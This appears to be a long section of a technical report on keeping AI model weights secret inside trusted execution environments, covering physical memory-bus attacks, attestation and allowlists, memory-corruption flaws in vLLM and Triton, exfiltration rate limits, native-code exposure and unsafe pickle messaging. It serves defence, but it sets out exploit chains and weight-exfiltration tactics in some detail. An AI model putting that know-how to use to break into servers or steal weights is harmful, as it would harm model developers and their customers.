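Designs that shield only part of a model and send disguised weights or data to an ordinary GPU have their own vulnerabilities. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports one common to existing lightweight schemes for disguising the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports another in designs that save time by reusing fixed, precomputed secrets.

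### Why the chip makers won't fix it

Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), names 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says they are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (an update to the chip's internal instructions) can't change the memory encryption in current processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use.

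Putting physical attacks out of scope makes some sense for a cloud company's data centre. *Physical integrity* describes Google's data centres, which have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. Installing an interposer there would mean getting past all of this, probably with help from people who might reveal the plan. The exclusion makes less sense for a server held by a customer such as a bank, where a technician with a key to the server room needs only an excuse to open the server.

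### Proof of location and approved processors

Chuang and colleagues mention two defences that TEE users had begun to adopt after the attack. One is to verify that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre. The other is to send secrets only to processors on an allowlist of those known to be in secure places.

An ordinary Intel attestation report doesn't include the processor's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes two attempts to add this information. In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. More automated versions exist only as a specification. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let a machine's operator sign a statement that it controls that processor, but Intel had not yet released the tools.

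Neither method protects much against the customer's own staff. If a bank houses its own servers, even a perfect proof of location would only show the developer that the processor is in the bank's server room, where the suspected thief works. Under Intel's scheme, the bank itself would sign the statement as the operator. Proof of location is more useful against someone who moves the server elsewhere or impersonates it from another site.

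An allowlist gives more protection by limiting access to processors the developer has approved. Suppose the developer approves the 16 processors in the bank's eight servers. Every report identifies the processor it supposedly came from, so a thief can no longer use a key extracted from a second-hand server and has to open one of the eight approved servers instead. If a technician at the bank does that, however, the forged reports carry an approved identity and pass the check.

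A developer that runs the key service has one more chance to notice the attack, because the thief still has to request the key to the weights. The developer could refuse requests outside planned restarts or ask a person to approve each one. A technician could wait for a planned restart, but would then have to explain why the real server didn't come back up, or get the service to release the key twice. If the bank runs the key service, the developer may never see the request.

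Physical access is also a problem for AWS's AI Factories. According to *Physical integrity*, AWS's Nitro isolates workloads without the hardware memory encryption of a conventional TEE and doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access. That assessment is of AWS's own cloud, but in an AI Factory the customer's staff may be just as close to the machines. Protection would then depend on how well AWS locks and monitors its equipment in the customer's building.

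Hardware that resists tampering would address the cause more directly. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort, is working on a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny manufacturing variations instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. *Physical integrity* describes this as a four-year programme and predicts that complete TEEs of this kind are years away. A better signing chip would also solve only part of the problem, because an attacker with access to the memory bus may still be able to read an application's own keys as long as main memory uses deterministic encryption.

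## Memory-corruption exploits through the inference server

An attacker who takes over the server program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read the weights without forging an attestation report or physically tampering with the hardware. Flaws in the server matter most where the hardware protection works, because an administrator who can no longer just copy the memory has to look for a flaw in the software, like any user who can only send requests.

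The third premise in the argument for secrecy is that attackers can't find usable flaws without the source code. Researchers have found several serious flaws in vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, two popular programs for serving models. Both are open source, so these cases can't show how well secrecy works. But we can still ask what the attacker needed to know at each step, and whether a closed product would have hidden it.

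Attestation doesn't help much here, because a memory-corruption exploit changes the running program but doesn't change the measured files. An attestation report signed after the attack would normally look the same as one signed before it.

An administrator can also reach more of the software in a TEE than an ordinary user can. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the customer's network. Programs inside the TEE look up network addresses, open encrypted connections and ask a key service for keys. An administrator can pose as the server at the other end and send malformed replies, which may trigger a flaw in the code that reads them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend leaving out every library and program that the service doesn't need, since a flaw in any of them could let an attacker into the TEE.

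### From an overflow to control of the program

The earlier example, in which a user sends 5,000 bytes to a field with room for 1,000, is a buffer overflow (a buffer is the block of memory a program sets aside for a piece of data). Often the overflow causes only a wrong answer or a crash. To take control, the attacker has to overwrite an address that the processor will jump to, such as the one where it continues after finishing the current function.

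The attacker then needs a useful address to put there. The W^X rule usually keeps the processor from running instructions that arrived as data, so attackers use the address of code the program has already loaded, such as a standard function that starts other programs. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the counterpart of KASLR for ordinary programs, makes that address hard to find by moving the code each time the program starts. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, and the code moves again when it restarts.

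ASLR fails if the program reveals one of its own addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a leak in vLLM that reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. In bits, the attacker's uncertainty fell by

$$\log_2 \frac{4 \times 10^9}{8} \approx 29$$

Suppose the server takes one minute to restart after each wrong guess. With 4 billion equally likely locations, an attacker needs 4 billion attempts on average, or about 7,600 years. With 8 locations, the attack takes about 8 minutes. The attacker has to trigger the leak again after every restart, but that takes only one more request.

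### The vLLM video flaw

This attack, catalogued as CVE-2026-22778, combines the leak with an overflow. It affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

The leak came from an error message. For models that accept images as well as text, vLLM passed the images to PIL, a Python library. If a user sent an invalid image, PIL's error message included the memory address of the object holding the image, and vLLM returned the message to the user unchanged. That address was a roughly predictable distance from a standard library the attacker wanted to use, which left only a few possible locations for the library.

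The overflow was in the code that decodes videos. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that vLLM passed videos to OpenCV, an open-source library that included its own copy of FFmpeg, an open-source video decoder. A video can consist of JPEG2000 pictures, which may have a full-size channel for brightness and two smaller ones for colour. The file can specify which channel goes where. The decoder didn't check that the data would fit, so a malicious file could send the brightness data to a colour channel's buffer and overflow the smaller buffer.

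OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the project's advisory as kept in a database of open-source flaws, gives the example of a picture of 150 by 64 pixels. Brightness takes one byte per pixel, and the colour channels have half the width and half the height:

$$150 \times 64 - 75 \times 32 = 9{,}600 - 2{,}400 = 7{,}200\ \text{bytes}$$

The decoder writes 7,200 bytes past the end of the buffer. The overflow is always three quarters the size of the brightness data, so the attacker can control it by choosing the picture's size. If the extra bytes replace an address that the program later jumps to, the attacker can run commands on the server.

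According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but deployments that don't serve a video model aren't affected. vLLM requires no password or key by default. Even if the operator had turned on access keys, one route into the server processed the malicious file before checking the key.

A closed-source vLLM would have leaked the same address to anyone who sent a broken image, because the address was in the server's reply. An experienced attacker would have recognised it without reading any code. FFmpeg's source code would still have been public. Secrecy would mainly have hindered outsiders who had no copy of the product. They would have had to guess that the server used OpenCV and FFmpeg and work out its memory layout from outside, while a customer could have examined the binary.

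### Flaws that a closed product inherits

The FFmpeg flaw has its own number, CVE-2025-9951. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, it was reported on 4 August 2025. MITRE published the official record, *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), which covers FFmpeg versions before 8.0, on 9 September. NVD published its entry on the vLLM attack on 2 February 2026. In the almost five months between the two publications, anyone who knew that a product contained the old decoder could look up a serious flaw in it.

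Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* confirms that the attack depends on the FFmpeg flaw and lists three of the company's commercial AI products that it can affect. Red Hat's software is largely open source, but a closed product with the same decoder would be just as exposed, because shipping a library only in compiled form doesn't add the missing check.

A vendor can't easily hide which libraries a binary uses, because many libraries contain their own version numbers. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examines compiled libraries that Python packages bundle as private copies. The researchers studied the 50 most common ones by hand and wrote a small rule for each that finds the version number in the compiled file. The version number may be in a function that reports it, in a variable or in readable text.

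Readable text can help an analyst identify the libraries in a program even after it has been stripped. *Automatic Library Version Identification, an Exploration of Techniques* (Rinsma, 2017) compared six ways of recognising libraries and found that those based on readable text worked best. One of these text-based methods correctly identified several libraries inside a single stripped file. If the vendor also removes the text, an analyst can compare the code itself. *LibDB* (2022) recognises libraries and their versions from the features of individual functions and from which functions call which.

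Obfuscation might defeat these tools, but the vendor would have to apply it to every library in the product. Encrypting the program image would work better, but the customer could still send the server a file that triggers a known flaw and see whether the server crashes.

### Triton's private memory

The overflow in the vLLM attack came from a third-party library. The security company Wiz also found a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's own code for Triton. Wiz reported the chain in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in August.

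Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a Triton component that runs models written in Python. The component's C++ core exchanges data with a separate Python process through shared memory, a region that both processes can read and write. Each region has a unique name that outsiders aren't supposed to know.

Wiz's researchers sent a request that exceeded the limit of one of Triton's private shared-memory regions, and the error message contained the region's full name. Triton also lets users register their own shared-memory regions, so that large inputs don't have to travel over the network. It didn't check whether the name a user supplied belonged to one of its private regions, so the researchers could register the private region as if it were theirs, then read and change its contents through ordinary requests.

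Wiz describes two ways to get from there to running code. The attacker can corrupt data structures in the region, some of which contain memory addresses, or forge the messages the two processes exchange. Wiz withheld the details. It lists theft of proprietary models first among the possible consequences.

The exploit chain uses three vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a write outside the intended memory and gives it a severity score of 8.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) describes an information leak triggered by a very large request and scores it 7.5. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* describes the third, CVE-2025-23334, as a read outside the intended memory.

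Closed source would not have hidden the start of this chain. The error message disclosed the name, and a vendor has to document a shared-memory feature for customers to use it. But closed source would have made the last step harder, because an attacker has to know how the component arranges its data to turn write access into control of the server. Anyone can read this in Triton's source code, but with a closed product they would have to recover it from the binary. That would take a customer some time, and an outsider without a copy might never manage it.

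Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, who competed in the Pwn2Own hacking contest, with finding another flaw in how Triton handles internal messages. An attacker without a password can combine it with other flaws to run code as root, the account with full control of the system.

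Attackers can sometimes execute code without corrupting memory. In 2026 NVIDIA disclosed ways to bypass Triton's authentication, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) both list code execution as a possible result. A server written entirely in a language that checks memory accesses could still have such flaws.

### A flaw that a source-code scan found

The best case for keeping source code secret is what a new employee found at the security company Trail of Bits. New staff there practise by running the company's tools on an open-source project of their choice. This employee chose Triton and, within a month, found two memory-corruption flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311.

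Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes using Semgrep, a program that searches source code for risky patterns, to find several places where Triton reserved memory on the stack, a limited area that holds the working data of running functions. The amount reserved depended on how many pieces the request arrived in. A typical request is in one piece, but a user can send one as a very large number of tiny pieces, and Triton then reserved 16 bytes for every 6 bytes it received. A 3-megabyte request was enough to overrun the stack and crash the server in its default configuration.

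Both flaws scored 9.8, which is higher than the published scores for Wiz's chain. Yet the employee couldn't turn the crash into code execution, even after writing a program to try many variations. (Severity scores are evidently a poor guide to how close an attacker is to the weights.)

Nobody could have run this search without the source code. The compiled program reserves the memory in the same way, so a person or a tool that reads machine code could have found the pattern, but somebody in their first month probably couldn't have found it as a training exercise. Publishing the code made the flaws easy to find with the right tool, but it didn't ensure that anyone would report them quickly. At least one had been in Triton's public code for more than five years.

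### A check that another library switched off

vLLM had a different memory-corruption flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-62164. It involved embeddings, which are the numbers that a model normally computes from a user's text. vLLM also let users send embeddings directly, as a table.

When most entries in a table are zero, a file can save space by storing only the nonzero entries and their positions. To rebuild the table, a program writes each value at its position. If the table has room for 100 entries but the file lists a value for position 5,000, a program that doesn't check the position first will write far outside the table.

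PyTorch, the open-source library that vLLM used to read these tables, can make this check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped making it by default, and vLLM didn't switch it back on. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* lists vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1 as affected. A malicious table could crash the server and might let the attacker run code, though OSV's advisory describes no working exploit. OSV rated the severity on the assumption that the attacker needs basic access rights, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* says no authentication was necessary.

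A closed server that read tables the same way would have had the same flaw, and its programmers could have introduced it just by updating PyTorch. An attacker who followed PyTorch's public changes might have suspected the flaw and sent a malformed table to test for it. The attacker would have needed to know that the server accepted embeddings, but vendors normally tell customers which inputs a product takes.

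### Finding flaws without the source

Researchers also find memory-corruption flaws by working directly on binaries. In February 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published four such flaws in nvJPEG2000, NVIDIA's library for decoding JPEG2000 images on GPUs. Two of the reports include disassembled instructions and debugger output, and their crash logs have question marks in place of most of the library's function names.

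Talos' *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 cSIZ out-of-bounds write vulnerability* (2025) follows one number through the machine code. A JPEG2000 file states how many components, such as colour channels, the picture has. In Talos's test file there were three. The library multiplied this number by 788 and asked for that many bytes of memory, so each component evidently took up 788 bytes:

$$3 \times 788 = 2{,}364\ \text{bytes}$$

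Further on, the file supplied settings for component number 64. The library calculated where that component would be,

$$64 \times 788 = 50{,}432\ \text{bytes}$$

from the start of the block, and wrote there. It never checked whether the file had a component with that number. An analyst doesn't need the programmer's names or comments to notice this. Both calculations multiply by 788, and the library never compares the component's number with the three it made room for.

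The crash log in Talos' *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 Coding Style Component index out-of-bounds write vulnerability* (2025) shows a test program called "nvjpeg2k_fuzz", which suggests that Talos used fuzzing. In fuzzing, a program feeds a library huge numbers of slightly damaged files and records which ones cause a crash. This requires a copy of the library that runs, but not the source code. Source code makes fuzzing more efficient, because a researcher can compile a version that reports memory errors precisely and shows which parts of the code the tests have reached. Researchers who only have a binary can use slower substitutes, such as Valgrind, which Talos used. It monitors an ordinary compiled program and reports accesses to memory the program shouldn't touch.

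Talos's reports contradict the third premise if it means that attackers can't find flaws without the source code. They are weaker evidence about whether attackers can exploit such flaws, since Talos demonstrated crashes and judged code execution possible but didn't describe a finished exploit. Talos also didn't report how long the work took. Language models are likely to reduce that time, as Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's work on closed-source programs suggests.

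### Rehearsing on a private copy

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it, and an exploit that depends on the exact arrangement of memory may fail hundreds of times before it succeeds. An outsider has to make these attempts on the live server, where each failure may crash the service and alert the people who run it.

A customer with a readable copy of the server program can test exploits on an offline machine, where the developer doesn't see the crashes and limits on user requests don't apply. The Trail of Bits employee automated this with a small program that sent a request, recorded the state of the crashed server, restarted it and tried the next variation. An attacker can do the same for months and send the real server only the version that works.

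The attacker can practise the exploit without the secret weights. If the server program is a generic loader, it can probably run an openly available model instead, perhaps after some changes to bypass the request for a key. The exploit might then need adjusting for the real model, which uses memory differently.

An exploit can still fail after a leak. The leak in vLLM left eight possible locations, so an attacker would have needed eight attempts on average, seven of which would have crashed the server. If the customer runs the server, the crash logs belong to the customer. The developer is more likely to notice if it runs the key service and the server needs a new key after every crash, because it then sees a series of unexplained restarts.

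Encrypting the program image helps considerably against these exploits because it leaves the attacker without a copy to practise on. The protection comes from the TEE, not from withholding the source code. If the vendor shipped an earlier release unencrypted, or built the server mostly from public software, the attacker can practise on that instead.

### Getting the weights out

None of these published attacks extracted weights from a TEE. Wiz, Trail of Bits and Talos each found the flaws they describe and reported them to NVIDIA. In 2026 NVIDIA fixed flaws in Triton and in DALI, its library for processing images and video, and heise online's *AI Tools* reported no indications of attacks at the time. The danger to weights in a TEE is an inference from the facts that the server program inside the TEE can read them and that researchers keep finding ways to take over server programs.

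A thief who controls the program still has to move the weights out of the machine. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to the host, and the model's answers leave the same way. The customer controls the host and the network, and can ignore or remove any alarm there.

The limit on outgoing data therefore has to be inside the protected environment and out of the server program's reach, because an attacker who takes over the program can switch off any limit it sets for itself. For example, the vendor could put a small separate program between the server and the tunnel, perhaps in its own confidential virtual machine, and let it pass only a fixed number of bytes per second.

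How much this helps depends on the rate. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens per second for all its users together, at about four bytes of text each. It then needs to send only 40 kilobytes per second, plus some overhead. For the trillion-parameter model, with weights of 1 terabyte, the times are:

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1.25 GB per second (a 10-gigabit link) | 13 minutes |
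| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| 40 KB per second (text for 10,000 tokens) | 289 days |

A limit of 1 MB per second gives the developer more than a week to notice that something is wrong, and a limit close to the real volume of text gives it 289 days. The thief can shorten these times by having code inside the TEE round the weights from eight bits to four before sending them, which halves the amount of data and usually leaves a fairly good model. If the customer has eight servers with the same model, the thief could also take over all of them and copy a different part from each. Together, these two methods reduce 289 days to about 18. A developer that sets such limits should also patch the software quickly, so that the thief loses access before the copy is complete.

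The thief may need to send out only the decryption key, because the customer already has the encrypted weight files on its own disks. The key to a cipher such as AES-256 is only 32 bytes long, so a hijacked program that still holds the key can put it in a single answer, and no practical limit on the volume of output will stop it. The server should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, or leave the decryption to a separate component so that it never has the key. The key service should also refuse to release the key a second time for the same launch, since a hijacked program could request it again and present attestation reports that still look correct.

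## How much of a serving stack is native code

Memory corruption needs native code. Python checks every list access and stops with an error if the position doesn't exist, so pure Python code doesn't overflow buffers. Most popular inference servers, including vLLM, are written mainly in Python. But an attacker could still take over vLLM with a malicious video because a C library it called had a buffer overflow.

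How much of a stack can contain such flaws therefore depends on what one counts. There are three places to measure the share of native code:

1. the server's own repository (the project's collection of source files)
2. everything the server needs to run, including libraries, drivers and the operating system
3. the code that untrusted input reaches

The third measure matters most for the weights, but it is the hardest to get and changes with the kinds of input the vendor accepts. All three should leave out Rust because, although it also compiles to machine code, its compiler rejects most programs that could corrupt memory.

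### The server's own repository

GitHub calculates each language's share of a repository in bytes. In an undated copy of vLLM's repository with 15,376 commits, Python makes up 88.0%, CUDA 6.4%, C++ 3.9% and C 0.3%. The native share (CUDA, C++ and C) is 10.6%.

For other servers, directories of public code list only the largest language. Ecosyste.ms listed Python for SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, in January 2026 and for NVIDIA's Triton in December 2025. For TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, Ecosyste.ms listed C++ in March 2025, but Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* listed Python in August 2026. The table also includes llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference (TGI).

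| Server | Languages in the repository | Date | Code that first reads a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python 88.0%, CUDA 6.4%, C++ 3.9%, C 0.3% | undated | Python, with a parser in C |
| SGLang | mainly Python | January 2026 | Python, with a parser in C |
| TensorRT-LLM | mainly C++, later mainly Python | March 2025, August 2026 | Python, with a parser in C |
| Triton | mainly Python | December 2025 | C++ |
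| llama.cpp | mainly C and C++ | undated | C++ |
| TGI | mainly Python and Rust | undated | Rust |

These labels are crude. TensorRT-LLM's label would change if Python went from 49% to 51%, even if NVIDIA removed no C++. NVIDIA's *TensorRT LLM* page still describes components for both Python and C++ runtimes.

A directory labels Triton "Python", which is misleading because C++ code handles its HTTP requests (HTTP is the protocol that web browsers and most AI services use). A new employee at Trail of Bits found a risky stack allocation in that C++ code, affecting eight kinds of request, including ordinary inference requests. For most of them, authentication is optional and off by default, so an attacker's bytes reach native code immediately.

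The repository share also includes code that never runs on a customer's server. Factory's *vLLM*, a machine-generated guide to the project, counts about 1,170 test files and about 290 model implementations. A typical server runs one of those models and none of the tests.

### Everything the server needs

The 10.6% figure excludes most of the native code on the machine. The Python interpreter is a C program, and PyTorch is largely C++ with a Python interface. Media decoders, CUDA libraries, the GPU driver and the operating system are also mostly C or C++.

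Suppose a server has 1 million lines of its own, 10.6% of them native, and that its dependencies add 10 million lines, of which 8 million are native. The native share of the whole is then

$$\frac{0.106 + 8}{1 + 10} \approx 74\%$$

The 10 million figure is invented, and a real count could be very different depending on which code is included. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, but most of them are drivers for hardware that an AI server doesn't contain. Someone who wants the share to look high can count them all, so the second measure isn't much better than the first as a guide to risk.

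Some parts of a serving stack are already closed. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the licences of the software in a vLLM test set-up. vLLM, PyTorch and FlashAttention-3, which speeds up one of the model's main calculations, are open source. The CUDA Toolkit and cuBLASLt, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices, are proprietary, while AMD's equivalents are open source. NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its GPU driver that runs in the Linux kernel, but not for the GPU's firmware or the part of the driver that runs in ordinary programs.

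A vendor that builds a closed product from these parts adds its own server and perhaps its own kernels, a fairly thin layer of new secret code between public libraries and NVIDIA's closed ones. If that layer is written in Python, it isn't very secret, because Python programs shipped without source code usually contain bytecode, an intermediate form that keeps most of the programmer's names. Compiling the code to machine instructions hides it better, but rewriting the server in C++ to do this also adds places where memory corruption can occur.

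### A text request

In a typical vLLM installation, a text request passes through roughly these steps:

| Step | Software | Language | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the packets | operating system | C | their size, number and timing |
| Decrypt the connection | usually OpenSSL | C | the encrypted records |
| Split the request into headers and body | HTTP parser | C | headers, lengths, number of pieces |
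| Read the fields and check them | JSON reader, validation library | C and Rust | names, values, nesting |
| Turn text into tokens | tokeniser | Rust | the text |
| Group requests into batches | vLLM's scheduler | Python | length and sampling options |
| Run the model | PyTorch, kernels, CUDA libraries, driver | C++ and CUDA | which tokens arrive, and how many |

Native code handles most of these steps, but some are more dangerous than others. A flaw in the HTTP parser could be serious because the user controls the structure of its input, including the lengths it reads. By the time the data reach the GPU, they are integers from a fixed range, such as 0 to 150,000, and the server has already checked how many there are, so an attacker has much less room to supply unexpected input. The closed CUDA libraries are mostly used at this later stage, while the code that reads the attacker's raw bytes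 is mostly public.

Some features let risky input reach deeper into the serving stack. If users can choose the format of answers, they can send a description of it, which vLLM may pass to xgrammar, a C++ library that compiles the description into rules for choosing tokens. vLLM's support for user-supplied embedding tables was another such feature.

Native code can also be hard for a user to reach with malicious input. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) cites eight catalogued memory flaws in llama.cpp from 2024 to 2026, one of which bypassed the fix for an earlier flaw. At least six are in the parser for GGUF, llama.cpp's format for model files. If the vendor supplies and signs the model file, neither a user nor a host administrator can feed that parser a malicious one. The parser flaws matter more if customers may load their own models.

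### A video request

If a user instead sends a video, or a URL for the server to fetch one from, vLLM's Python code passes the file to FFmpeg. FFmpeg works out how the file stores its pictures and sound, then decompresses the pictures. Both steps depend on thousands of lengths, offsets and settings in the file, all of which an attacker can choose.

The attacker also chooses the decoder. FFmpeg supports hundreds of formats and, unless the vendor has restricted it, selects the decoder that matches the file. The vLLM attack used the JPEG2000 decoder. The operator of a video service probably expects clips from phones and security cameras, and may not know that the server also accepts video made of JPEG2000 pictures.

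Here is how this changes the third measure, again with invented numbers. Suppose a text request passes through 10,000 lines of Python and Rust and 5,000 lines of C that read its bytes. The native share of the exposed code is 33%. A video adds 40,000 lines of C and C++, so the share becomes

$$\frac{5{,}000 + 40{,}000}{15{,}000 + 40{,}000} \approx 82\%$$

vLLM's own repository is 10.6% native code because it doesn't include the decoder. The code exposed to a server's users can therefore be mostly native even if the server is mostly Python.

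### How often memory flaws are the serious ones

Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogues each year are memory-safety flaws, which include memory corruption. In 2020 Google's Chrome team reported about the same share for Chrome's high-severity flaws. Android's security documentation cites both companies' figures as evidence that the problem isn't specific to Android, and Google (2024) calls 70% the industry norm.

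Android's share used to be slightly higher than that. According to Google, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time, based on data for nearly all of 2025.

Google attributes this mainly to Rust. Its programmers wrote more and more of Android's new code in Rust, without rewriting all of the old C and C++, and Google found that the share of memory-safety flaws closely followed the language of new code. This makes sense if most undiscovered flaws are in new code, because researchers have had years to find the flaws in old code.

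Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. The C and C++ code is also older on average, so people have had more time to find flaws in it. But even if the Rust estimate is 100 times too low, the rate for C and C++ is still 50 times as high.

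The 70% figure probably doesn't apply to inference servers. It comes from Windows, Chrome and the older parts of Android, which contain huge amounts of C and C++. Much of an inference server is Python, where most bugs aren't memory-safety errors.

Studies of AI software do find mostly other mistakes. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 251 flaws that researchers and vendors had disclosed since January 2024 in 18 projects. They grouped the flaws to find patterns that recur across projects. The largest groups they highlight are:

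- 16 flaws that let a user exhaust a server's resources
- 13 ways around access controls
- 11 that make a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice
- 9 in which loading a model file could run an attacker's code

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorted GitHub security advisories by type. Code injection was the most common with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted bytes back into a program's objects. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found 85 cases of unsafe deserialisation among problems that developers had reported. It also found 162 memory and resource problems, but that count includes both buffer overflows and programs that run out of memory.

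None of these three gives a share for memory corruption that is comparable to Android's. Their samples also include a lot of software other than inference servers, such as tools for building AI agents, and they undercount native flaws in dependencies. Dong and colleagues kept only records that belonged to an AI project, so their data would omit an FFmpeg flaw that nobody has connected with a particular server, even if it is exploitable there.

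The way researchers search also affects what they find. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sends valid requests to vLLM and SGLang in many combinations and at different times. The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed 10, though its table by type adds up to 13. In seven cases, the server mixed up saved working data from different requests, so one user's answer could contain another user's information. In another, a request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, then stalled them completely. These were errors in how the servers shared data and time between valid requests, and Rust wouldn't automatically prevent them. The tool doesn't send malformed videos, so it couldn't have found the decoder flaw.

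Memory corruption thus probably accounts for a minority of the known flaws in inference servers. It still deserves disproportionate attention because it can let an attacker take over the server process and get the weights, whereas flaws that only exhaust the server's memory or stall its users don't expose them.

### Rust, fewer decoders and separate processes

Under Chrome's Rule of 2 guideline, code may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it is written in an unsafe language such as C++, and it runs with high privileges. FFmpeg inside an inference server has all three, if we count access to the weights as a high privilege. A vendor can fix this by removing any one of them.

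The vendor could replace the decoder with one written in Rust. According to Vander Stoep, Chrome's developers have done this for PNG images, web fonts and JSON. Among inference servers, TGI already uses Rust to receive requests, and vLLM's developer instructions now include a command for building a Rust front end. Rust also solves the vendor's dilemma about secrecy, because it compiles to machine instructions about as hard to read as those from C++.

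Video decoders are harder to replace than request handlers because they contain a lot of hand-tuned code and users expect them to support many formats. Rust doesn't completely guarantee safety either. The one flaw Google found in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

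That overflow would have been harmless on most phones anyway. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, puts inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of one crashes instead of overwriting something else. A vendor can also use a hardened allocator like Scudo with existing C and C++ code, but it might not have stopped the vLLM attack, because the attacker chose the picture's size and could keep the blocks small.

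Removing unneeded decoders takes much less work. A vendor can compile FFmpeg with support for two or three common formats and leave out the rest. A server without the JPEG2000 decoder would have been immune to that overflow. This works best for obscure formats that few people have tested and hardly any customers use. It doesn't fix flaws in the remaining decoders, and a vendor that sells video analysis can't remove every decoder.

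For those, the vendor can run the decoder in a separate process that can't read the weights or the key. The process receives the video and returns plain pixels. The server calculates how many bytes to expect from the picture's width and height, and rejects anything else. For 32 pictures of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, that is

$$32 \times 1{,}280 \times 720 \times 3 \approx 88\ \text{million bytes}$$

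Copying this data within a server's memory at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 9 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the model's response time. An attacker who takes over the decoder process gains some control over the model's input but needs a second flaw, for example in the operating system, to reach the weights.

I think this is the best of the three remedies for a vendor with valuable weights, because it also protects against undiscovered flaws. vLLM already runs its engine in a separate process from the one that receives requests, but this doesn't help much if both processes run under the same account and can read the same files. A decoder that runs on the GPU, such as NVIDIA's nvJPEG2000, is harder to isolate because it needs access to the device that holds the weights.

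### Taking over a server without memory corruption

Separate processes have to exchange messages, and several inference servers did this unsafely. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a series of such flaws that the company disclosed in 2024 and 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported them in November.

The servers packed Python objects with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, and sent them between processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can include calling any function, such as one that starts another program. A process that unpacks a malicious pickle runs the attacker's code. This doesn't require memory corruption, so the attacker doesn't need to get past ASLR or W^X. The affected servers accepted pickled messages over network connections without checking who had sent them.

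Oligo found this vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Programmers had copied it from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server.

Meta replaced pickle with JSON, which can hold only data, and Modular switched to another data format. vLLM replaced the affected engine with a newer one. NVIDIA made TensorRT-LLM check an authentication code, which a sender can calculate only with a shared secret. This blocks senders without the secret, but a hijacked process that has it can presumably still send malicious pickles to the other processes. According to Oligo, SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

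Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It identified them by the bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection starts, so the number doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

A user who can only send prompts normally can't reach these internal connections, but a host administrator may be able to. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-parameter model needs at least two eight-GPU servers, and the messages between them cross the customer's network. If the servers accept unauthenticated pickles, the administrator can send one to run code inside the TEE, where the weights are decrypted, even if the vendor has removed every memory-corruption flaw.

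## Who finds the flaws first when the source is closed

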